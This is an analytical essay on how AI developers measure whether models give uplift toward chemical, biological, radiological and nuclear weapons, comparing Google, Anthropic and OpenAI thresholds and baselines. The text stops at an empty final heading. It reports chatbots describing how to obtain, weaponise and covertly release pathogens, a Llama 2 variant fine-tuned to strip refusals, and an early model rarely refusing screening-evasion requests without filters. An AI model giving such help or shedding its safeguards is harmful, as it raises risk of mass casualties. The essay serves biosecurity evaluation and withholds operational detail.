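# Uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse: why developers call model answers accurate but incomplete

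## What developers report about CBRN misuse

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the four kinds of weapon that governments group together because a single attack could harm many people. The most capable AI models can discuss the science behind all four, so their developers test before release whether a model would help someone build or use such a weapon. They call that help "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

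Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) states that the model provides "accurate and occasionally actionable information" on CBRN subjects but "generally fails to offer novel or sufficiently complete and detailed instructions". Google therefore concluded that the model would not "significantly enhance the capabilities" of threat actors with low to medium resources, where a threat actor is a person or group whom the testers assume to intend harm.

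### Dual-use knowledge and safety frameworks

AI developers cannot easily avoid the subject, because most of the relevant knowledge is dual-use: the same facts and techniques serve medicine, industry or energy as well as weapons. A virologist asking why an experiment failed may need the same answer as someone developing a weapon, and a developer that removed all of this knowledge from a model would also take it away from medical researchers. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research institute RAND, host Deanna Lee cites a 2026 demonstration by scientists that AI models can design entirely new viruses. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, but Lee still considers the result a warning. Her guest, the biologist Steph Guerra, hopes that AI systems will also speed up the discovery of treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

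The large developers have published frontier safety frameworks. These are procedures for assessing whether a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, could contribute to severe harm, and for deciding what to do if it could. Google has had one since May 2024 and assessed Gemini 3 Pro under the third version, from September 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy.

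Each framework centres on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. Google calls such a threshold a Critical Capability Level, and the relevant one here is CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it if the uplift it gives low to medium resourced actors in a set of reference scenarios results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The sentence about Gemini 3 Pro explained why Google decided that the model had not reached this level.

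Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows what a developer does after deciding that a model has crossed a risk threshold. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations in real time and block dangerous ones, and it controls which customers may be exempted from them. It pays outsiders to look for ways around the safeguards and prepares to respond quickly when they succeed. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. These measures cost money, and classifiers can also hinder legitimate biologists, so the threshold decision is as much practical as scientific.

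A developer may keep mitigations in place even after concluding that a model has not reached the capability level. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it, but kept CBRN mitigations as a precaution. When the evidence does not allow Google to rule out the level, it labels the model accordingly and adds mitigations. It treated an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, this way until further analysis satisfied the company that the model fell short.

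The evidence for these decisions comes from what the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body, calls by the name in its title: procedures for determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety. Three kinds of test do most of the work:

- **Question sets.** Testers put a fixed list of questions to the model, either multiple-choice or open-ended, and grade the answers.
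- **Expert red-teaming.** Specialists play the attacker and try to draw harmful help out of the model.
- **Trials with people.** Researchers give one group access to a model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with the same task.

Google drew on all three for Gemini 3 Pro, although the people in the trial had used older models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Taking the verdict apart

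Nearly every adjective in Google's sentence depends on a comparison that the sentence leaves out. "Accurate" is the easiest to assess, since a specialist can check a statement against the scientific literature. But Google DeepMind describes the content of its multiple-choice questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm, and the same caution seems right for correct answers in general. Someone following a long procedure needs the right advice at each point where it could fail, including points that nobody thought to test.

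Whether an answer is complete depends on who is reading it. Instructions that a professional could follow may leave a beginner stuck, because the professional fills the gaps from experience. Similarly, an "actionable" answer is one that is detailed and correct enough for the actor in question to carry out. Google's red-teamers deal with this by dividing each scenario into stages and trying to get help that would be useful to a specified kind of actor at each stage. "Complete" in the verdict therefore means complete enough for that actor and that task, and the result could change if either did.

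Red-teamers also judge novelty by comparing the model's answers with a short summary, for each stage, of what a person could learn from the internet alone. This is a reasonable way to isolate the model's contribution, but it can miss help that is useful to a particular user. A fact may be on a public page that few people would find, or make sense only alongside facts from other pages. A user may learn a great deal from a model that collects and explains such facts, even though all of them were already public. Google found that its model could save people time in this way, but judged the saving too small to matter. How much weight to give such savings is one of the main disputes in the field.

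Whether help counts also depends on who receives it. Google's threshold concerns actors with low to medium resources, which describes their money and equipment more than their training. A doctoral student with no budget and a wealthy group with no scientists would want different help. The threshold excludes well-resourced actors, along with anything a model might do for them, but at least one other developer is concerned about them. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

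The verdict depends mostly on the word "significantly". Google ties it to expected harm, meaning the size of a possible harm weighted by its likelihood. A model can therefore speed up an attacker's work somewhat and stay below the threshold, as long as it barely increases the likelihood or scale of a catastrophe. But nobody can measure expected harm. Google calls its estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data on such attacks, and it uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention. The final step is what it calls a "holistic, expert-led decision". Two competent panels could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether the help was significant, and the wording of the threshold would not settle the question.

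### Where the developers now stand

The Gemini 3 Pro sentence describes one company's view of one model in late 2025, not the industry's current position. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's web page for its framework reports still listed only the one for Gemini 3 Pro, but the framework had by then reached version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. According to a summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version adds Tracked Capability Levels, which lie below the critical ones and require the company to assess and reduce a risk once it becomes significant, before it reaches a critical level. Google has also announced a more advanced model, Gemini 4 Argon, and a verdict on Gemini 3 Pro does not apply to it.

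Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and to deploy it. A model meets CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it could stand in for the handful of world-leading specialists whom even a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capability and judged that it did not cross CB-2. Treating it as having CB-1 capability was a precaution. Anthropic says it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and reasons that Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models it had already treated the same way.

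A month earlier, Anthropic had also decided that Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model in this field, fell short of CB-2, but it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It added that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is nearly the opposite of Google's sentence, and it concerns the actors that Google's threshold leaves out. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, it described the uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons as limited, though with some uncertainty. Anthropic therefore still uses wording similar to the Gemini verdict, but now for a model in the middle of its range.

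OpenAI likewise uses two levels. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. "Critical" means that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI executives said they expected forthcoming models to reach the high-risk classification soon. Since July 2025, the company has treated models as High in biology and chemistry. This treatment now extends beyond its flagship models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models in that family, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient.

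Like Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High label is precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra exceeded the company's warning scores on three of four laboratory-knowledge tests, but acknowledges that further trials in real laboratories might change the conclusion. A High label therefore means that OpenAI will not assume novices would fail with the model, which is much weaker than a finding that they succeeded. Astra did not exceed the Critical threshold on any of the newer tests.

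In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI again placed its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at High in biology and chemistry. Outside readers have mostly found little sign of a jump. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with early access to the model, describes it as highly capable, with mixed changes and no "distinct step change" in biology. More worryingly, SecureBio found that an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when OpenAI's external filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, and versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

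The evidence on novel threats is thinner. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a pilot exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no guardrails. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might when looking for dangerous ideas, and reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. The panel was small, and OpenAI withheld the specific findings for safety reasons, so outsiders have only the general conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the models deserve the Critical label in biology, but he is not confident that they don't.

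The developers' thresholds differ too much for these verdicts to show that Gemini 3 Pro was safe and its competitors' models are dangerous. Google's threshold covers all four kinds of weapon and requires additional expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cover chemical and biological weapons and depend on whether the help to less expert people would be significant or meaningful. A model could plausibly give identical answers under all three frameworks and reach the threshold in only some of them. The models also differ in age, with a full year between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the gap between "not reached" and "High" must come from the models and some from the thresholds, but the published verdicts alone do not show how much comes from each.

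## How uplift is defined, and whether public information counts

Uplift is the difference between an actor's chance of successfully building or using a weapon with a model's help and the same actor's chance with only the baseline. The baseline is whatever the testers assume such a person would have without the model, usually internet search. An alarming answer from a chatbot isn't enough to establish uplift, because it doesn't show what the same person could have done without it.

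The actor has to stay the same in both attempts. A virologist with a model will get further than a beginner with a search engine, but most of that gap comes from the virologist's training.

Testers also have to decide which version of a model to test, because safeguards change how much help a user receives. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but a looser limit on what it will answer. On one test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and assesses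 the safeguards separately.

### Three measures of the same change

An actor's chance of success is p₀ with the baseline and p₁ with the model. There are three common ways to compare them. The absolute difference is p₁ − p₀, and the risk ratio is p₁/p₀. The odds ratio is the odds of success with the model divided by the odds with the baseline, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

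Suppose an actor's chance of success rises from 1% to 2%. The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The table compares this change with a rise from 50% to 51%.

| Measure | Formula | From 1% to 2% | From 50% to 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | p₁ − p₀ | 1 percentage point | 1 percentage point |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 2 | 1.02 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 2.02 | 1.04 |

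A newspaper could correctly report the change from 1% to 2% as "AI doubles the chance of a successful attack" or as "AI adds one percentage point". The absolute difference is more useful for estimating harm because it gives the number of extra successes, which here is one per hundred attempts. The risk ratio is better for showing that something about the task has changed a great deal, even when success remains rare.

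Trials often report odds ratios because the statistical methods researchers use for yes-or-no results produce them directly. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, as here, but not when success is common. If a model raised success on an easy task from 40% to 80%, the risk ratio would be 2 and the odds ratio 6, and a reader who took the 6 to mean "six times as likely" would be badly misled.

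Small probabilities are also very hard to measure. With the usual statistical conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Those people would also have to try to make a weapon, which nobody should do. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as written plans or harmless laboratory tasks, on which success is more common. Estimating p₁ and p₀ for a weapon from an improvement on the substitute requires a further judgement that the trial can't supply.

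### Expected harm, and whether time saved counts

A success rate describes one attempt by one kind of actor. To estimate the danger to the public, one also needs to know how many attempts there will be and how bad a success would be:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × success rate × severity of a success

To continue the invented example, suppose that 50 actors each make one attempt every five years, or ten attempts a year in total. If 1% of attempts succeed and each success kills 1,000 people, expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 100 deaths a year. Most years would have no deaths, and about once a decade there would be a thousand. If a model raises the success rate to 2%, expected harm doubles to 200 deaths a year, with a successful attack about every five years.

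Now suppose the model leaves the success rate at 1% but halves the time an attempt takes, so that each actor makes one every two and a half years. With 20 attempts a year, expected harm is 20 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 200 deaths a year, the same as when the success rate doubled. Yet the absolute difference in the success rate is zero, the risk ratio is 1, and a trial that recorded only whether people succeeded would show no uplift.

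So saving time can count as uplift, but the effect isn't always large. The example assumes that only time limits how often actors try, and that they try again as soon as they can. Someone who runs out of money or is arrested after the first failure won't try again, however quickly the first attempt went. The effect also depends on how much time the model saves. If it removes one week of reading from a two-year project, the number of attempts can rise by only about 1%, which in this example means one more expected death a year.

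Saving the same week could also change other terms in the formula. Someone who would have given up during the reading may now carry on, which adds an actor. A careful person may spend the week checking the plan, which raises the success rate. Google found that the uplift from Gemini 3 Pro was mostly time saved and judged it insufficient. In doing so, it made an assumption about how attackers would use the time. That assumption may well be right, but transcripts of a model's answers can't confirm it.

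OpenAI's definitions leave some doubt about whether speeding people up counts as uplift. A model reaches the High level if it enables novices to create known threats, which depends on whether they can succeed. But OpenAI describes that level's risk as an increased "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, and attacks become more frequent if people attempt them more often. On a literal reading, a model that only made capable people faster could increase the risk without meeting the definition of High.

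Severity also needs a cut-off, and OpenAI has published two. Its Preparedness Framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The invented attack with 1,000 deaths clearly counts under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but whether it counts under the Preparedness Framework depends on how many people it injures.

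### Choosing a baseline

None of these figures means anything until someone has fixed p₀, and developers fix it in different ways.

The most common baseline is internet search, which Google used when its experts compared Gemini 3 Pro's answers with what a person could learn online. This baseline is practical because an experimenter can give the control group a browser and see what they do. But search engines now show AI-written answers. Unless the experimenter turns these off, the "internet only" group is using AI too, and the measured uplift will be smaller than the uplift over search without AI answers.

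OpenAI avoids this problem by naming a year. Its High level requires meaningful help relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared. The wording appears in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework and in the later Frontier Governance Framework. It may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

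Measuring uplift against a fixed year, such as 2021, keeps later AI progress from being counted as part of the baseline. But testers can't give a control group the internet as it was in 2021, so they have to estimate what people could have done with it. If new laboratory services or newly published papers have made an attack easier since then, the comparison may also attribute their help to the model.

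Anthropic's early safety policy used a similar idea without a date. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) quotes the policy's definition of a model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse "as compared to non-LLM baseline of risk". An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The baseline can therefore change as the internet changes, but it excludes chatbots.

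The remaining choice is to compare a new model with models that people can already use, which can give a quite different result. Google DeepMind's test of whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people is an example from another field. The model did better than a baseline without generative AI but showed no significant uplift over earlier models. Someone who read only the comparison with earlier models might conclude that AI had added nothing.

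### How a moving baseline hides growth

Comparing each model with the one before it can make a whole series look harmless. Suppose, again with invented figures, an actor has a 1% chance of success using only the internet, four models come out one after another, and a developer considers uplift significant if it at least doubles the chance of success.

| Model | Success rate | Compared with the previous option | Compared with the internet alone |
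|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| B | 2.0% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| C | 2.7% | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| D | 3.6% | 1.3 times | 3.6 times |

No model doubles the success rate of the one before it, so the developer could release all four and truthfully report each time that the new model added little. With the fourth model, the actor is 3.6 times as likely to succeed as with the internet alone. If the developer had used the fixed baseline, it would have had to act at model B.

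Still, comparing a model with existing ones is legitimate, because it helps the developer judge what releasing that model would change. If anyone can already download an equally helpful model, withholding another may not protect anyone.

Open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for download, make the problem worse because they raise the baseline permanently. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can stop further downloads but cannot recall existing copies. Once one company has published a capable model, every later developer can cite it as the baseline.

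OpenAI's rules include a version of this reasoning. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". It should prevent OpenAI from matching the least careful company, although OpenAI's safeguards could still end up weaker than if the other company had used comparable ones.

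Developers should publish both comparisons. Comparing a model with a world before chatbots shows how much AI has added in total, which governments need to know to plan their defences. Comparing it with existing models shows what that single release adds. This second number is smaller, and a developer that publishes it alone leaves out what it knows about the total.

### The 2023 studies and marginal risk

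Two of the earliest studies of chatbots and biological weapons had no proper baseline. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students without a scientific background, working with instructors in three groups of three or four, had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models. Within the hour, the chatbots had named four candidate viruses, explained in general terms how people might obtain them, and suggested options for someone without laboratory skills.

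The researchers concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The exercise doesn't support so strong a conclusion. No group worked with a search engine alone, so there was no p₀. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes it harder to tell what the chatbots contributed. They had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, and nobody tried to carry out any of the advice. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and accepted that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert to a pandemic, which they attributed mainly to gaps in public knowledge about suitable viruses.

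Later that year, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) did make a comparison in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, but it was between two versions of the same model, Meta's open-weight Llama 2. They held a hackathon in which participants put openly malicious questions about a historical pandemic virus to the ordinary version and to "Spicy", a version further trained to remove its refusals. The ordinary version usually refused, while Spicy gave some participants nearly all the key information they would need to obtain the virus.

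This is good evidence that people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and that doing so affects what it will say. It isn't evidence of uplift beyond what the internet provides, because both groups of answers came from a model. If the participants could have found the same information just as quickly with a search engine, Spicy added nothing. The hackathon had no group that could test this.

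Kapoor and colleagues made roughly this criticism in 2024. Their subject was the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk that such models add to what existing technology, or closed models, already make possible. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
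3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Produce evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. They found no account of the existing risk and no evidence of marginal risk in the study by Gopal and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues did not assess the classroom exercise in this way, but the same gaps are easy to see there. They wrote that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but that it can't on its own show that open models have made society less safe.

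They also observed that the information open models can give about pandemic viruses is already on the internet. Two early trials with control groups had by then found no significant advantage for people with a chatbot, and information might not be the main obstacle to an attack. The point that the information is public has become the standard reply whenever a chatbot gives an alarming answer.

### Does repeating public information count?

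Set out in full, the reply is an argument with three premises:

1. A model gives an actor uplift only if the actor can do more with it than with the baseline.
2. The baseline includes everything on the public internet.
3. Everything that the model told the actor was already on the public internet.

The conclusion is that the model gave no uplift.

Premise 1 is the definition. Premise 3 is a factual claim that a specialist can check passage by passage, and it will often be true. Premise 2 is ambiguous. It may mean that the actor has access to the internet, as a control group does when given web browsers, or that the actor already has all the relevant knowledge the internet contains. Access is the realistic baseline, but the conclusion follows only if the actor has the knowledge. The argument must therefore also assume that without the model this actor would have found the same information,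 recognised it as right, fitted it together and trusted it, without spending enough extra time, effort or money to make a difference.

For an experienced specialist that may be close to the truth. For other people there are several places where it could fail.

A person has to find public information before they can use it, and it is hard to search for a technique without knowing its name. A chatbot will supply the name from a clumsy description of the problem. It may also raise matters the user never thought to ask about, which a search engine does much less.

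The person then has to choose a method. A search may turn up a dozen for the same task, of different ages and for different purposes, and a beginner has little basis for choosing among them. In the exercise by Soice and colleagues, the chatbots directed students to the same published methods an expert would have picked, which the researchers considered one of the more worrying results.

Combining the sources takes still more work, because scientific papers assume that their readers know the field, and a long project draws on several fields. The students asked the chatbots follow-up questions and, within an hour, moved from choosing a virus to planning how to obtain it. The exercise didn't test whether they could have done so with a search engine, but it's at least plausible that they would have been slower.

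The model's advantage is most doubtful when it comes to checking information. A published method has named authors, and other laboratories may have used it. A chatbot gives correct and incorrect statements in the same confident tone. In the MIT exercise, the chatbots failed to mention an essential requirement for one of the four viruses, and a beginner could not have noticed. An error like that could waste months, so a model that repeats public information can also set an attacker back.

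Small improvements at these points can add up. Suppose that a plan depends on ten pieces of public information, and that someone using a search engine has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the person then has a one in ten chance of managing the practical work, the overall chance of success is about 1%. Now suppose that a model provides only public information but raises the chance of getting each piece right to 85%. The probability of getting all ten right rises to about 20%, and the overall chance of success to about 2%, as in the example at the beginning of the section.

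The calculation also illustrates a stronger sceptical argument than the observation that the facts are online. If the person's chance of managing the practical work is one in ten thousand, the model still nearly doubles the chance of success, but only from about 0.001% to 0.002%. The uplift is negligible because practical skill is the obstacle, regardless of where the information came from. Kapoor and colleagues also made this argument. Trials can test it because it is a claim about laboratories and people.

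Kapoor and colleagues' framework doesn't support the simple version of the public-information argument. They applied all six steps to sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Although people had been making such images with Photoshop for years, the researchers judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable, partly because the models had made the job much easier for people without the skills. If greater ease counts there, it should count for weapons too, provided someone can show that models make the work easier.

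OpenAI's documents take a middle position. The company tracks a risk only if the outcome is "net new", but this includes outcomes that a particular actor could not have achieved before, or not at that cost. Putting a known weapon within reach of a less capable person would qualify. The Frontier Governance Framework, however, places a model that "aggregates publicly available information within distinct domains" in the lowest of three CBRN tiers. More surprisingly, it also places a model that gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters there. The middle tier is for models that give novices the kind of help they would get from talking to an expert, if a non-specialist would find that help difficult to obtain from the open internet or manuals. OpenAI therefore accepts that difficulty of access matters, but it doesn't say how much difficulty is enough, or which tier applies to a model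 that combines public information from several fields.

### The New York Times transcripts

The argument reached a wide audience in April 2026, when Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* appeared in The New York Times. It reported on more than a dozen conversations that biosecurity experts had with chatbots and shared with the paper. The article also ran in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The chatbots described how to obtain genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it in public places, and some suggested ways to avoid detection.

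An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, to test its chatbot, which he said was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Many of the other conversations came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who co-authored both 2023 studies and has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. A third scientist, who remained anonymous, asked Google's Deep Research tool for a procedure for making a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words. He said the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have helped a malicious person significantly.

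The three companies said the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had examined Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model and found the information publicly available and not harmful. It added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the virus procedure. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need in order to act. OpenAI said one exchange would not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

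Only Google's reply depends on the information being public. This is a weakness because showing that a fact is online doesn't show how hard it would have been for a particular person to find it and see its importance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's replies are about usefulness, which is the right subject, but the article reports no test to support either one.

The transcripts are no better evidence of uplift than the 2023 studies, because again nobody reported what the same people could have found in the same time without a chatbot. The experts also chose which conversations to share, and they knew what to ask, so a beginner might not have got as far. The paper rightly omits the dangerous details, but this means readers can't compare the answers with public sources.

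The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, since experienced people often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, was also more concerned about experienced people. He compared a virus to a Swiss watch, which he doubted an amateur could take apart and reassemble.

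In one case from the article, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician in August 2025 and accused him of preparing an attack with a toxin. A lead investigator told the Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had been looking for information that was already online. Even if so, that doesn't settle whether ChatGPT made that information easier for him to get. His use of AI-powered search also shows how hard it has become to tell what he would have found online without AI.

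Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, thinks the net effect of chatbots on present risk is relatively limited. Because his view concerns the total effect today, it is compatible with a few of the transcripts being helpful to somebody. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), quite a few scientists think existing precautions are adequate.

National security specialists are more worried. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. Because the question combined the present with the near future, some of the 70% may agree with Endy about the present risk. The specialists differ more clearly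 from Kuhn and Palacios, because they thought the main danger was AI lowering the barrier for less skilled actors, while the two virus experts were thinking of people who already know what they are doing.

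## Which threat actors the tests have in mind

Each developer describes its attacker differently, so their thresholds don't settle this disagreement over which attackers to fear. Google and Anthropic both use the word "resourced", which covers several things, and an attacker can have some of them without the others.

### What an attacker may lack

Someone who wants to build a weapon may lack any of at least seven things, and a model helps with some of them much more than others.

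| What the actor may lack | What a model can do about it |
|---|---|
| Training | Explain the science and answer questions, but not provide practice in a laboratory |
| Money | Replace some paid advice |
| Equipment | Explain how it works, but not supply it |
| Access to materials | Little directly, since suppliers and laboratories control access |
| Time | Shorten reading, planning and data analysis |
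| Helpers | Do part of the work of a colleague or consultant |
| Persistence | Suggest what to try after a failure, which may keep someone going |

A trained biologist with no money already knows much of what a chatbot would explain, but still needs a laboratory and materials, which a chatbot cannot supply.

A wealthy group with no scientists has the opposite problem. It can rent premises and buy ordinary equipment, but it needs someone who knows how to use the equipment, and any specialist it approaches might refuse or go to the police. If a model could do the specialist's work, the group would save a salary and, more importantly, would not have to approach anyone. It would still risk being detected, because the model's developer may be monitoring the conversation.

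A laboratory technician fits neither description, because the technician has little money but works for an employer that has already bought the equipment and may hold the materials.

Persistence is probably the attacker's trait that tests measure worst. Último Segundo, a Brazilian news site, lists it with practical knowledge and access to materials as something a real attempt would need, but a two-day exercise can't show who would still be trying after a year of failures.

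### How the frameworks define their actors

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) referred to a "low-resourced actor". Seven months later, *Version 3.0* (2025) widened this to "low to medium resourced actors", and *Version 3.1* (2026) kept that wording and added a lower level of harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the July 2026 wording of CB-1 and CB-2. The table compares these definitions with OpenAI's two levels.

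| Framework and level | Actor | What the model must do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google 2.0, CBRN Uplift 1 | "a low-resourced actor" | Significantly assist with dual-use scientific protocols, so that the actor's ability to cause harm rises substantially | "a mass casualty event" |
| Google 3.0, CBRN Uplift Level 1 (unchanged in 3.1) | "low to medium resourced actors" | Give uplift in reference scenarios | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
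| Google 3.1, CBRN Tracked Capability Level | "low to medium resourced actors" | Give uplift in reference scenarios that creates a material risk of attacks | "significant but not severe harm" |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science or engineering degrees | Significantly help them make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and deploy it | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
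| Anthropic, CB-2 | "a well-resourced team" | Substitute for scarce specialists in developing a novel weapon | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| OpenAI, High | "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enable a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle | As for High |

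In version 3.0, Google changed the type of risk its threshold covers as well as the actor. The threshold moved from one actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event to expected harm, which also depends on the number of attempts. Both changes make the threshold wider, but it is also vaguer, because Google doesn't put a number on "severe scale" and the phrase means little without one, whereas "mass casualty event" has a rough everyday meaning.

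The level that Google added in April 2026 covers smaller attacks. Before then, a model could have helped a poorly funded person carry out an attack with a modest number of victims without reaching any CBRN level in the framework. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough, at the critical level and asks for less evidence at the new one. It doesn't put a number on "significant" or "severe" harm, so outsiders can't tell where one ends and the other begins.

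Google doesn't define "medium resourced" either. It considers these actors unlikely to pose as serious a risk of stealing its model weights as a class of attacker that RAND associates with cybercrime syndicates. This is the closest Google comes to setting an upper limit. It suggests the actors are weaker than organised crime, at least at hacking, but gives little indication of their laboratory capabilities.

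Anthropic defines the threat actor for CB-2 more precisely, as a well-resourced team that might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The model would replace specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. Anthropic compares the team's prospects using the model with its prospects using only the best AI models of 2023, so help that those older models could already give doesn't count.

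Neither OpenAI's definition of "novice" nor Anthropic's CB-1 describes a person with no scientific education. An engineering graduate who has never worked in a biology laboratory would meet Anthropic's definition, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would consider the degree relevant.

Which threshold covers a given person, if any, depends on these differences. The wealthy group with no scientists could fall under CB-1, which doesn't mention money, if its members have some technical education, but Google's threshold probably excludes it. The trained biologist with no money, trying to make a known weapon, falls under Google's threshold but none of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because CB-1 and High cover people with less training, and CB-2 and the expert part of Critical cover novel weapons. A model that significantly helped undergraduates would probably help the biologist too, and the resulting safeguards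 would apply to both. But a model that helped only the biologist might not reach any threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The rewording of CB-2

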